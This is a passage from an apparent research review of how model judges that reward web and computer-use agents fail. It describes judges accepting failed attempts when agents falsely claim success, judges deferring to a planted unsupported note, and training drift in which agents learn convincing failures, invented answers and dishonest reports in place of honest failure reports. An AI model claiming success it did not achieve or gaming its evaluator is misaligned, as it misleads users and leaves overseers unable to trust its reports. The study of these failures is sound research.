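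- With a different selection of screenshots, accuracy changed by less than half a point, and 5–7% of verdicts changed.

Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6–9% of verdicts, so the choice of screenshots had no more effect than chance. The text had a much larger effect, even though the judge's instructions included a warning that the history might falsely claim success. If a verdict follows the text, a failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success is likely to pass.

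The examples in AgentRewardBench fit this explanation. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to filter a list, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. A third had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box but only put it in the basket, which the judge called a purchase.

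However, the experiment by Sun and colleagues doesn't fully establish that false claims cause the wrong acceptances. Removing the text made judges less accurate, so on balance the text helps them. To isolate the effect of false claims, an experiment would have to change only the claims.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could use tools to gather their own evidence. It added one false note that appeared to come from an authority but contained no evidence about the task. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected the decisive evidence. Sometimes the judge checked the result, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases it made up support for the note or stopped investigating as soon as something seemed to confirm it. An agent's claim about its own work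 may influence a judge less than an authority's, but this is direct evidence that an unsupported statement can override what the judge has seen.

The agent's account can't be the whole explanation either. The recordings in *AgentHorizon* include screenshots and actions but no reasoning or closing claim, and several judges still accepted about half of the hard failures. When Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues ran one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, without showing it the instruction, it accepted 98.9% of all recordings, including both successes and failures. An attempt can look complete even if the agent doesn't say it is, and the judge then has to notice the one detail that doesn't match the instruction.

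OpenWebVoyager's judge is less exposed to misleading reasoning because it reads the task, the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the agent's thoughts. However, it can't catch mistakes that don't appear in that input.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. On four kinds of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It had flagged the same runs just as often before the faults were inserted, so it was not detecting them, though the rates could be mistaken for partial success. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Steps are much easier to check on a support desk with exact text records than on a live website, where Claude 3 Sonnet's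 step verdicts made PAE's agent worse.

Giving the judge more screenshots doesn't reliably reduce its errors. Wan and colleagues tested a judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B on 123 attempts in which a single screenshot was enough to decide the verdict, and always included that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while the share of successes it accepted rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't have this effect, so the amount of input wasn't the problem for this judge. The extra screenshots apparently led it to give less weight to the decisive one and to accept more attempts. In the phone tests, too, 16 sharper screenshots gave better results than 192 blurry ones at the same cost.

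### Different judges make the same mistakes

If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. In OSReward, a majority vote of the top three judges scored only about one point higher than the best single judge.

The top judges tended to struggle with the same trajectories, and this changed little when the judges came from different companies. For 99% of the trajectories, at least one of the 27 judges gave the correct verdict, but you can't tell which judge was right by taking a vote.

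In the phone tests, the GPT-5-mini judges' persistent errors included 18 wrong acceptances, and the Qwen judges made 17 of the same ones. Only five of GPT-5-mini's 30 wrong rejections were also errors for Qwen. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models differ more in what they wrongly reject than in what they wrongly accept. That would be a problem for training, because a second judge would need to catch the wrong acceptances.

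It also weakens the safeguard of training with one judge and testing with another, because the second judge may well accept the same wrong answers as the first.

### Rule-based checks make mistakes too

Rule-based checks, the alternative to a judge, also make errors. In AgentRewardBench, the official checks had a precision of 83.8%, clearly higher than any judge's, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One task asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. Its check accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

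As a result, the checks understate agents' success rates, while judges usually overstate them. On WebArena, the experts counted 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's attempts as successes, compared with 50.0% for the GPT-4o judge and 25.6% for the checks. The checks and the judge both ranked an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL above the GPT-4o agent, but the experts put the GPT-4o agent nine percentage points ahead.

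*WebArena Verified* went through all 812 WebArena tasks to repair checks like these. For the one agent it tested, the repairs reduced wrong rejections by about 11%.

The best evidence in the judges' favour comes from Wan and colleagues, who ran a judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent over about 1,000 trajectories that already had rule-based verdicts. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71. A person reviewed those cases without knowing the source of each verdict, and sided with the judge in 48 and with the rules in 23. That gap is bigger than luck would explain. A test that treats the rule-based verdicts as correct will therefore count many of the judge's correct verdicts as errors.

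Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with the rule-based checks in OSWorld and found that 88% of the judges' errors were wrong acceptances. Some of these were probably successes that the checks failed to recognise. The three-to-one ratio from OSReward doesn't have this problem because it is based on human labels. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the judges' accuracy dropped from 76% to 57% for attempts longer than 16 steps.

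But the 48 cases don't show that judges in general are better than rules. The person reviewed only the disagreements, so nobody knows how often the rule and the judge were both wrong. The Codex judge is also far stronger than the GPT-4o of 2024 and can investigate a trajectory with tools. Rules vary in quality too. On phone tasks from AndroidWorld, Wang and colleagues found that the official check agreed with people 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best of the three judges they tested.

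Human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 of the better-looking trajectories that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected eight. In one, the agent was supposed to open an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. When Wan and colleagues had an expert judge 278 deliberately difficult trajectories once, without discussion, the expert matched the final labels 80.9% of the time. So differences of a few points between judges may be due as much to errors in the labels as to the judges themselves.

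### How many accepted attempts are failures?

None of these studies measured how often GPT-4o was wrong during OpenWebVoyager's training, but the acceptance rate puts a limit on it. Let

- a be the acceptance rate;
- t be the share of successful attempts that it accepts;
- f be the share of failed attempts that it accepts;
- s be the agent's true success rate.

(In the formula for the generation-verification gap, the letter a stood for what is t here.) The accepted attempts are a mixture of real and false successes:

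a = s·t + (1 − s)·f

Solving for the true success rate gives

s = (a − f) / (t − f)

and the precision is s·t / a.

In OpenWebVoyager's first round, GPT-4o accepted 10.4% of first attempts. If the agent had failed every task, this would also be the share of failures GPT-4o accepted. Any real successes would have raised the acceptance rate above that share, so GPT-4o can't have accepted much more than 10.4% of failures. In OSReward, GPT-4o accepted 31% of failures. That figure can't apply here, because at that rate GPT-4o would have accepted at least 31% of OpenWebVoyager's attempts.

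There are three likely reasons. A quarter of the agent's first attempts ended without an answer, and those are easy to reject. The agent was weak, so its failures were probably more obvious than those of agents built on Claude or Gemini. And the judge didn't read the agent's reasoning.

That still leaves a wide range of possibilities. The table uses t = 96.8%, GPT-4o's figure from OSReward. The last column covers all of the roughly 2,007 first-round attempts. GPT-4o accepted 152 of them, or 7.6%.

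| Failures wrongly accepted (f) | Precision on first attempts | Precision over the whole first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 88% |
| 2% | 82% | 75% |
| 5% | 55% | 36% |

For first attempts with f = 2%, the true success rate is (0.104 − 0.02) / (0.968 − 0.02), or 8.9%. The precision is then 0.089 × 0.968 / 0.104, which means about 82% of the accepted attempts are real successes. With f = 5%, the true success rate is 5.9% and the precision is about 55%.

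Precision depends mostly on f, because a weak agent fails much more often than it succeeds. If the judge accepts even a small share of the failures, there can be about as many of them as real successes. Changing t has little effect. With the 83.1% from AgentRewardBench instead of 96.8%, the precision on first attempts at f = 5% is still 55%.

This is also why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of the training set's quality. At f = 5%, GPT-4o would judge 95% of first attempts correctly, but 45% of the attempts it accepted would still be failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring f separately. A single figure, such as the 8.6% disagreement between Claude 3 Sonnet and the students in PAE, can't replace that measurement.

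Retries make false successes more likely. If the judge passes 5% of failed attempts (f = 5%) and its errors are independent, five tries at a task the agent can't do have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% chance of adding at least one false success to the training set. With f = 2%, the chance is 9.6%.

The agent tends to need few attempts at tasks it can do, while impossible ones get all five. Retries therefore go mostly to tasks where any acceptance is likely to be a mistake, so precision is lower over the whole round than on first attempts. At f = 5%, about 97 of the 152 accepted attempts would be false successes. If these are about as long as real successes, they would make up only 7–8% of the steps the agent trained on in that round, because its own attempts supplied only about 12% of those steps.

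But the judge's errors probably aren't independent. If a task has a tempting wrong answer, the agent may give it several times, and a judge that accepts it once is likely to accept it again. Suppose GPT-4o accepts half of the failed attempts on one task in ten and none on the others. The average is still 5%, but after five attempts only 9.7% of the impossible tasks yield a false success, less than half as many as with independent errors. The false successes would come from a few kinds of task and probably repeat the same few mistakes, which makes those mistakes easier for the agent to learn.

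## What happens when the judge's mistakes are trained on, round after round?

The judge's random mistakes fade as training goes on, but if it keeps accepting the same kinds of failed attempt, those failures spread until they make up a large part of what the agent does. In the most direct measurement so far, 75 steps of reinforcement learning raised one judge's acceptance rate by 30 points, while the real success rate, measured by rule-based checks of the same attempts, rose by only 5.

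### When a gap counts as drift

If a judge is too generous from the start, its acceptance rate will be higher than the agent's success rate, but that isn't drift unless the gap grows during training. At any moment, the gap is

a − s = (1 − s)·f − s·(1 − t)

where, as in the precision formula, a is the acceptance rate, s is the true success rate, and f and t are the shares of failed and successful attempts that the judge accepts.

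The gap is the share of attempts that are failures the judge accepts, minus the share that are successes it rejects. Suppose the judge misjudges 5% of failures and 5% of successes. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the gap is 4 points. If the agent improves to 50%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the gap is zero.

If the judge's error rates stay constant, the gap shrinks as the agent improves. The gap grows only if the error rates change, usually because the judge accepts a larger share of the failures. This can happen even if the judge itself stays the same, because the agent's failures change.

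### A model of repeated filtering

Suppose that training makes the agent reproduce exactly the mix of attempts that the judge accepted. Each round then multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its chance of acceptance, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

pₙ₊₁(x) = pₙ(x) · A(x) / aₙ

where

- x is a kind of attempt;
- pₙ(x) is its share of the agent's attempts after n rounds of training;
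- A(x) is the chance that the judge accepts it;
- aₙ is the acceptance rate after n rounds, which is the sum of pₙ(x) · A(x) over all kinds.

Suppose 10% of the agent's attempts are true successes, which the judge accepts 95% of the time. Another 85% are plain failures, which it accepts 5% of the time. The last 5% are convincing failures, which it accepts 99% of the time. A convincing failure might be an invented answer, since the agent can make it match the request perfectly, while a real success may leave some condition unproven.

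In the first round, the judge accepts 9.5 true successes, 4.95 convincing failures and 4.25 plain failures out of every 100 attempts, or 18.7 in total. True successes make up 50.8% of these (9.5/18.7), so that is the agent's success rate after training.

| Rounds of training | True successes | Convincing failures | Plain failures | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 18.7% |
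| 1 | 50.8% | 26.5% | 22.7% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 34.7% | 1.5% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 63.8% | 36.1% | 0.1% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 37.1% | under 0.1% | 96.5% |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the first two rounds, while there are still plain failures to remove. After that, the judge accepts 99% of convincing failures but only 95% of true successes, so the ratio of convincing failures to true successes grows by about 4% every round. Convincing failures would become the majority after 17 rounds, and after 50 rounds only about 20% of attempts would truly succeed. The acceptance rate would rise slowly throughout.

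The judge's standards never change in this example, but it accepts 10% of the agent's failures at the start and 95% after two rounds, because by then almost all the remaining failures are convincing.

Now suppose the judge makes just as many mistakes on the untrained agent, but at random, so that every failure has the same 10.2% chance of being accepted. The first round gives the same result. Over the next three rounds, the true success rate rises from 50.8% to 90.6%, 98.9% and 99.9%, because a failure would have to be accepted by chance in every round to persist.

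After four rounds, the judge accepts 94.9% of attempts when its errors are random and 96.5% when they are systematic. The acceptance rate alone would barely reveal the difference between the two agents, even though the one trained with random errors almost always succeeds and the one trained with systematic errors fails more than a third of the time.

### What the theory adds

The result for random errors also holds for reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found that when some verdicts are wrong, the outcome of training depends on t − f, known as Youden's index. If the index is positive, wrong answers eventually die out and the errors only slow learning down. At 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect judge. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. They confirmed the turning point at zero by training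 a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards.

They assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. In the example with convincing failures, the index starts at 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the theory would predict near-perfect success. But for convincing failures alone the index is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, so a judge that is good on average can still push the agent toward convincing failures.

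Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a more general version of the multiplication rule in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They use the example of an image generator that developers retrain on the pictures its users picked. They prove that variety shrinks over repeated retraining until only the outputs with the highest reward remain, among those the model could produce at the start. For a web agent, the reward would be the chance that the judge accepts an attempt. So with unlimited rounds, the agent ends up making only the attempts the judge accepts most reliably, whether or not they are right.

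Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* for a simpler problem, fitting a line to data. The model generates data points, a judge rejects those too far from its own line, and the model refits to the rest. Over many rounds, the model's line approaches the judge's. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the judge's is 2.3. A model that starts at 3 improves until it settles at 2.3. A model that starts at 1.5 improves until it reaches 2, then gets worse as it moves on to 2.3.

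In their analysis, a stricter judge changes how fast the model converges but not the final result. This limits the case for strict judges in filtered imitation. Rejecting more attempts helps if it removes failures that look like successes, but not if the judge is wrong just as often about the attempts it still accepts.

Filtering a model's output with a judge still works better than training on all of it. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a judge filtered that output, the digits became nearly as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images, but they degenerated without filtering.

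*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes instead of artificial ones, and found that they persisted without spreading. It trained models from three families to write programs, using test suites too weak to catch every bug. As training went on, false successes declined slightly in one family and stayed about level in the other two. Still, in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs.

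The multiplication rule gives a possible reason. A test suite normally passes every correct program, and a bug that gets past the tests once gets past them every time. Correct programs and programs with undetected bugs then both have a 100% chance of acceptance, so training doesn't favour either. A model judge is less predictable and may accept a polished failure more often than a messy success.

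### What changes outside the model

In the model, the agent trains only on accepted attempts and copies them perfectly, the tasks stay equally hard, and each kind of attempt keeps the same chance of acceptance. None of these assumptions holds exactly in OpenWebVoyager.

**Retained demonstrations slow both the improvement and the growth of the gap between acceptance and true success.** Only 12–15% of the steps in OpenWebVoyager's training rounds came from the agent's own attempts. Suppose that 15% of the agent's behaviour after each round comes from the accepted attempts, and that the demonstrations return the other 85% to where it started. In the example with convincing failures, true success then levels off at about 17% and acceptance at about 29%. The gap grows from 8.7 points to 11.6 instead of 33.6, but most of the improvement is lost too.

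Ferbach and colleagues similarly prove that if each round includes a fixed share of reference data, the model stays within a limited distance of that data, and its expected reward still ends higher than at the start. But mixing in demonstrations restrains good and bad changes alike, because it doesn't depend on which accepted attempts were wrong.

**New tasks remove some mistakes but not bad habits.** If the agent learns the wrong price for one flight, that won't help it with the next round's tasks. But a habit such as answering before checking every condition works on any task where the judge overlooks the same thing. OpenWebVoyager uses 480 new tasks per round, which should reduce memorised wrong answers but also gives the judge 480 more chances to accept a bad habit.

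Fresh tasks can also make things worse if the judge's verdicts influence which ones the agent gets. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) added errors to the verdicts in self-play, where a model learns from tasks proposed inside the same loop. Performance collapsed at a noise level where Youden's index was still positive and the theory for fixed tasks predicts only slower learning. Wrong verdicts changed the mix of proposed tasks, which then led to more wrong verdicts. The training signal diverged from real performance before the test results collapsed, which gave some warning. OpenWebVoyager's main loop avoids this feedback because it generates new tasks without using the verdicts, but SAGE and ACuRL don't avoid it.

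**Learning from one kind of attempt can improve another.** The model treats kinds of attempt as separate, but an agent that gets better at using a site's filters may also stop making some convincing mistakes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports this effect in a simulation where a small classifier trained for eight rounds and the judge accepted about 76% of its errors. The classifier learned from the correct answers to the items the judge had rejected, and its error rate fell from 43.8% to 30.4%, partly because it also improved on items the judge never flagged. When Rajput and colleagues added the accepted outputs to the training data, as filtered imitation does, the error rate fell only to 35.6%.

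**A better agent may fool the judge more often.** Rajput and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini check, without the answer key, solutions to school maths problems by models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. These were different models, not one model before and after training, but if the same happens during training, f will rise as the agent improves, even if nothing selects for convincing mistakes.

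### The signs in OpenWebVoyager

OpenWebVoyager can't show whether drift occurred, because He and colleagues didn't have people or programs check the judge's verdicts during training. They do report that the agent came to answer more often and sooner, and that it sometimes made answers up, which might point to drift.

On first tries, the share of attempts that ended in an answer rose from 74.6% to 91.5%, while the share that GPT-4o accepted rose only from 10.4% to 18.8%. Answers that GPT-4o rejected therefore rose from 64% of all attempts to 73%. These rejections show that the agent was too ready to answer, but they are not evidence that GPT-4o accepted wrong answers.

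The agent also took fewer steps on the WebVoyager test:

| Agent | Average steps when it gave an answer | Average steps when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 6.47 | 5.26 |
| After round 1 | 6.17 | 5.02 |
| After round 2 | 5.89 | 5.04 |
| After round 3 | 5.47 | 5.07 |

Successful attempts barely got shorter after the first round, so most of the drop in length came from failures. If the agent answered about as often on the test as in practice, its wrong answers came after roughly 6.9 steps at first and 5.6 at the end. If the agent were simply learning to use familiar sites in fewer steps, its successful attempts should have become shorter too.

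He et al. suspect a cycle in which the agent produces shorter trajectories, trains on them and then prefers short ones even more. Their counts don't support this, because the accepted trajectories used for training didn't get shorter. These averaged 6.2 steps in the first round, 6.5 in the second and 6.4 in the third, compared with 6.2 for GPT-4o's demonstrations.

A simpler explanation is that the training data contains almost only attempts that end in an answer. He et al. removed the demonstrations that GPT-4o hadn't finished, and the judge is unlikely to accept an attempt without an answer. The agent therefore trains on thousands of steps from attempts that end in an answer after about six, and almost none from long searches that found nothing. It could learn to answer at about that point whether or not it has found anything. This would happen even with a perfect judge, and it would explain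 both the rising finish rate and the shorter failures.

He and colleagues think the shorter trajectories may have made invented answers more common, but they give no count for each round. The agent could also have learned to invent answers in the imitation stage, since the demonstrations apparently included some of GPT-4o's failures. In PAE, however, where the judge's instructions warned about made-up answers, they became less common with practice.

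Even a small drift in GPT-4o's error rate would matter, though. Suppose GPT-4o accepted 96.8% of successes throughout, but accepted 2% of failures in the first round and 5% in the third. The agent's true success rate on first tries would then have risen from 8.9% to 15.0%. That is a gain of about 6 points, compared with the 8.4 points measured from GPT-4o's verdicts, so about a quarter of the apparent progress wouldn't be real.

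### Drift measured directly

To measure drift, researchers can give every training attempt two verdicts, one from the judge that the agent learns from and one from a rule-based check that doesn't affect training. Wan and colleagues did this when testing their judge, SeekJudge. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, with OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the slide program Impress and the operating system itself. They compared SeekJudge with two other model judges, OS-Themis and ACuRL's CUAJudge.

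The table shows the changes over 75 training steps, averaged over the three kinds of task. A positive gap means the judge accepted more attempts than the rules did.

| Source of the reward | Change in acceptance | Change in rule-checked success | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
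| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| The rules themselves | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement under CUAJudge, compared with about two thirds under SeekJudge. If these developers had seen only the acceptance rates, as developers working on live websites usually do, CUAJudge would have looked like by far the best of the three judges.

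CUAJudge was also stricter than the rules at the start, so a test on the untrained agent's attempts would have suggested that it was, if anything, too cautious. After 75 training steps, it was accepting far too many attempts. A judge's error rates before training therefore don't predict its error rates afterwards.

A judge with little drift doesn't necessarily train the agent well, either. The gap grew least with OS-Themis, but real success rose no more than it did with CUAJudge. In this experiment, drift mostly meant that the agent improved less than it seemed to, though it still ended up no worse than before.

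Some caution is needed because the rules make mistakes too, but a constant error rate would affect the start and the end equally. Those mistakes could explain a 25-point increase in the gap only if the agent had learned a great many correct solutions that the rules don't recognise.

SeekJudge also had an advantage because Wan and colleagues had adjusted its scoring with about 1,000 attempts by untrained agents, labelled by the same rule-based checks. Repeated runs typically differed by around two points in training success, so the difference between SeekJudge's drift (4.2 points) and OS-Themis's (2.9) means little. CUAJudge's drift of 25 points is much larger than that variation.

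The small number of tasks probably made drift easier. Each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training tasks, and each run drew 600 tasks, so the agent saw the same one about 25 to 50 times, with eight attempts each time. It could learn tricks for particular tasks as well as general habits. By contrast, OpenWebVoyager gives the agent at most five attempts at a task.

**A judge's verdicts can also hide a decline.** Rajput and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a stronger model's corrections whenever GPT-4o mini rejected an answer. The system delivered the small model's answer if GPT-4o mini accepted it and the stronger model's otherwise. According to GPT-4o mini, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round. The true error rate varied between 14% and 32%, while without training it stayed near 13%. This was a single run, and the training itself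 seems to have caused the decline, rather than the judge's mistakes. But the decline didn't show up in anything Rajput and colleagues could calculate from the verdicts.

### Why reinforcement learning may drift faster

OpenWebVoyager uses filtered imitation, and its agent has only three rounds to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning instead updates the agent after every small batch. If the judge wrongly rewards one attempt, the agent becomes more likely to try the same thing in the next batch, where it can be rewarded again. The agents in Wan and colleagues' experiment went through this cycle 75 times.

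The effect of a judge's mistake also depends on the training method. Filtered imitation weights every accepted attempt equally, while reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against its group gives more weight to a rare success. If the judge accepts one attempt in eight, that attempt scores about +2.6, but if it accepts seven, each scores only about +0.4. When the agent can't do a task, any accepted attempt is a false success, and if it is the only one accepted in its group, it gets one of the largest weights in the batch.

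Reinforcement learning also makes rejected attempts less likely, whereas filtered imitation only leaves them out of the training data. Suppose the agent says it couldn't find a suitable hotel, and the judge rejects this because the task isn't done. If another attempt invents a hotel and passes, reinforcement learning makes the agent less likely to report the failure honestly and more likely to invent a hotel.

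A few rounds of filtered imitation keep the agent close to its starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, n rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/n for moving away from that model, so three rounds correspond to a penalty of one third. Wan and colleagues used no such penalty, which corresponds to unlimited rounds.

This explains why reinforcement learning could drift faster, but nobody seems to have run both methods with the same judge and an independent check. The judge may well matter more than the method. With SeekJudge, reinforcement learning drifted only a little, and in OpenWebRL, filtered imitation made the agent worse.

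### When the agent never succeeds

Under the multiplication rule, a kind of attempt with a share of zero stays at zero. If the agent never truly succeeds at a task, every reward it gets on that task is for a false success, so training can only make it better at producing false successes.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut into place. Qwen3-VL-8B judged from video whether each attempt had succeeded. It often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the judge's reward kept rising, but the robot never completed the task.

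On a second task, placing a can, Gumbsch and colleagues measured the judge's errors on clips cut from successful demonstrations. The judge accepted every finished placement but also 26.1% of the clips that stopped too early, which gives a Youden's index of 0.74. Its mistakes were concentrated on moments when the robot was close to finishing, so a robot can learn to stop there even though the index looks safe.

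When the researchers gave the judge better instructions and changed nothing else, the robots learned much more, so the judge's mistakes had probably limited their learning. The better instructions also helped a real robot learn to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was about 20% higher with them.

This experiment trained a robot arm rather than a web agent, using reinforcement learning on one task at a time. In every round, OpenWebVoyager's agent had some real successes to learn from, although for more than half of its tasks the judge accepted no attempt.

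### A collapse that the judge didn't cause

An agent can also get worse under repeated training without any drift. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems using reinforcement learning, with rewards based on running the code rather than on a model's judgment. The share of problems solved rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

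The reward fell here, whereas with drift it rises or stays high while real success lags behind. Lin's explanation is that the model first gets better at using skills it already has, then narrows to a few brittle patterns and loses its broader ability to write code. That is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

The 200-step result comes from a single run, but Lin found similar rises and falls in shorter runs with several random seeds and with a smaller model. Penalties for moving away from a reference model, a common safeguard, didn't prevent the falls. A group-based method like the one in OpenWebRL ended ten short runs with better results (20.7% of problems solved, compared with 11.8%), but performance still fell about 17 points from its peak within each run.

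Some individual figures are hard to interpret. One model ended a run at 6%, but the next run, which continued from that model, began at 63%. The problems may have been easier, or the score may vary a lot from step to step, so a low score at the end of a run doesn't always mean the model has permanently lost the ability.

In OpenWebRL, the agent's score fell under filtered imitation even though GPT-4.1 was both judge and scorer. If the agent had mainly been learning to fool GPT-4.1, its score would probably have stayed high. The decline therefore looks more like Lin's collapse than like drift, and a more accurate judge might not have prevented it.

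## What keeps the judge's mistakes out of training?

No remedy so far keeps all of the judge's mistakes out of training. Better judges can accept far fewer failed attempts, but they usually reject more successful ones too, and the failures they still accept tend to be the convincing ones. Adjusting the rewards for the judge's known error rates doesn't help with these failures, because the same adjustment applies to every attempt.

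### Asking the judge four times

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train desktop and phone agents on verdicts from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The judge sees every screenshot from an attempt but nothing the agent wrote. It judges each attempt four times, with some randomness, and the attempt counts as a success only if the judge calls it one all four times.

To measure the effect, they labelled a sample of attempts by hand. The counts below assume that the sample had 47 real successes, which fits their percentages. The last column is the trained agent's success rate on OSWorld tasks in three everyday programs.

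| What the judge sees | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 35 of 47 | 44 | 44.3% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 29 of 47 | 25 | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four votes | 24 of 47 | 15 | 61.5% | 27.2% |

Hiding the agent's text from the judge removed 19 false successes and six real ones. This fits OSReward's finding that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account. Hiding the text made the OSReward judges less accurate overall, but they saw only the last five screenshots, so they had less evidence to use in its place.

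Voting removed another ten false successes and five real ones. In OSReward, a majority vote of the three best judges gained only about one point of accuracy, because the judges share many mistakes. Requiring a unanimous vote makes the judge stricter, but it doesn't correct shared mistakes either. If the judge accepts an attempt with probability q each time, the attempt passes four votes in a row with probability q⁴. An attempt with a 50% chance of acceptance gets through 6% of the time, one with a 90% chance gets through 66% of the time, and one that the judge always accepts still gets through every time.

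Requiring a unanimous vote therefore removes acceptances the judge is unsure about, whether they are right or wrong. This raises precision if the judge is less sure about the wrong ones, which seems to be the case here, since voting removed 40% of the false successes but only 17% of the real ones.

The vote lowered the share of successes accepted from 62% to 51%. If every success had the same chance of acceptance and the four verdicts were independent, the share would have fallen to about 14%, so the judge mostly repeats its first verdict. Fifteen of the 25 false successes still passed the vote, and repeatable mistakes like these are the ones that training can spread.

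Voting improved the agent's score by only 1.6 points, some of which could be luck, since repeated tests of the main agents varied by about a point. On all of OSWorld, an agent built on UI-TARS-7B rose from 17.7% to 20.2% after training that included the test tasks themselves, with the judge's verdicts used instead of the official checks. When trained on generated tasks alone, it reached 18.2%.

OSWorld also includes 30 impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. Judging from the published scores, the agent recognised about 27 of these before training and 21 afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that false successes may have made it overconfident, even though they had added impossible tasks to the training set to counter this. In the three-program test, leaving those tasks out of training lowered the success rate on impossible tasks from 41.3% to 22.1%.

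ZeroGUI also compares training methods, apparently with the same judge. Filtered imitation reached 24.5% when the agent kept making new attempts, while reinforcement learning reached 27.2%. Rule-based checks scored both, but without acceptance rates it isn't possible to tell which method drifted more.

Yang and colleagues argue for a strict judge because the agent learns what to do from a reward but learns much less from a missing one. The theory for random errors instead favors a lenient judge late in training. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the square of training time if the judge never misses a success, but only in proportion to training time if it misses some. The conflict probably arises because the theory assumes the judge's errors are random, which makes wrong acceptances look less harmful than they are.

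### Reading the evidence in smaller pieces

Extra screenshots lowered one judge's precision from 56% to 45%, even though the decisive screenshot was always among them. Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to avoid this. One model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles:

1. *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed.
2. *Ground* identifies the button or field that each action hit.
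3. *Seek* reads the resulting text timeline. If that isn't enough for a verdict, it picks one screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
4. *Analyze* answers the question from that screenshot alone.

Seek can ask up to eight rounds of questions. It then scores the attempt on seven scales, such as how much of the task is complete, and sorts every step into one of nine classes. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one. For reinforcement learning, the reward also includes the average step score.

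Wan and colleagues trained two agents on OSWorld tasks with each of four sources of reward. They then tested the agents on separate tasks with rule-based checks:

| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 22.91% | 30.15% |
| SeekJudge | 27.99% | 31.63% |
| CUAJudge | 24.50% | 25.11% |
| OS-Themis | 22.53% | 25.63% |

Averaged over both agents, SeekJudge led the rules by 3.3 points. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about two points, which gives this average a standard error of 1.15, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the lead. For a single agent, the standard error is about 1.6, so the 5.1-point lead with UI-TARS is fairly clear, but the 1.5-point lead with Qwen is not. The noise estimate comes from only three pairs of runs. It also doesn't cover the choice of test tasks, and there were only 12 to 24 tasks of each of the three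 kinds.

Training with the judge beat training with the rules on the test, even though the rules score that test. On the training tasks, however, the Qwen agent solved 56.2% when trained with the rules and 48.9% when trained with SeekJudge. The agents trained with the rules may have learned those few tasks too specifically, as ACuRL's agent did when it practised on the same tasks in every round.

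SeekJudge's scores may also help because they can rank two failed attempts that a rule would treat as equal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the UI-TARS agent reached 35.9% on the slide program Impress with only yes-or-no verdicts from SeekJudge, compared with 30.4% with the rules and 38.8% with the full scores.

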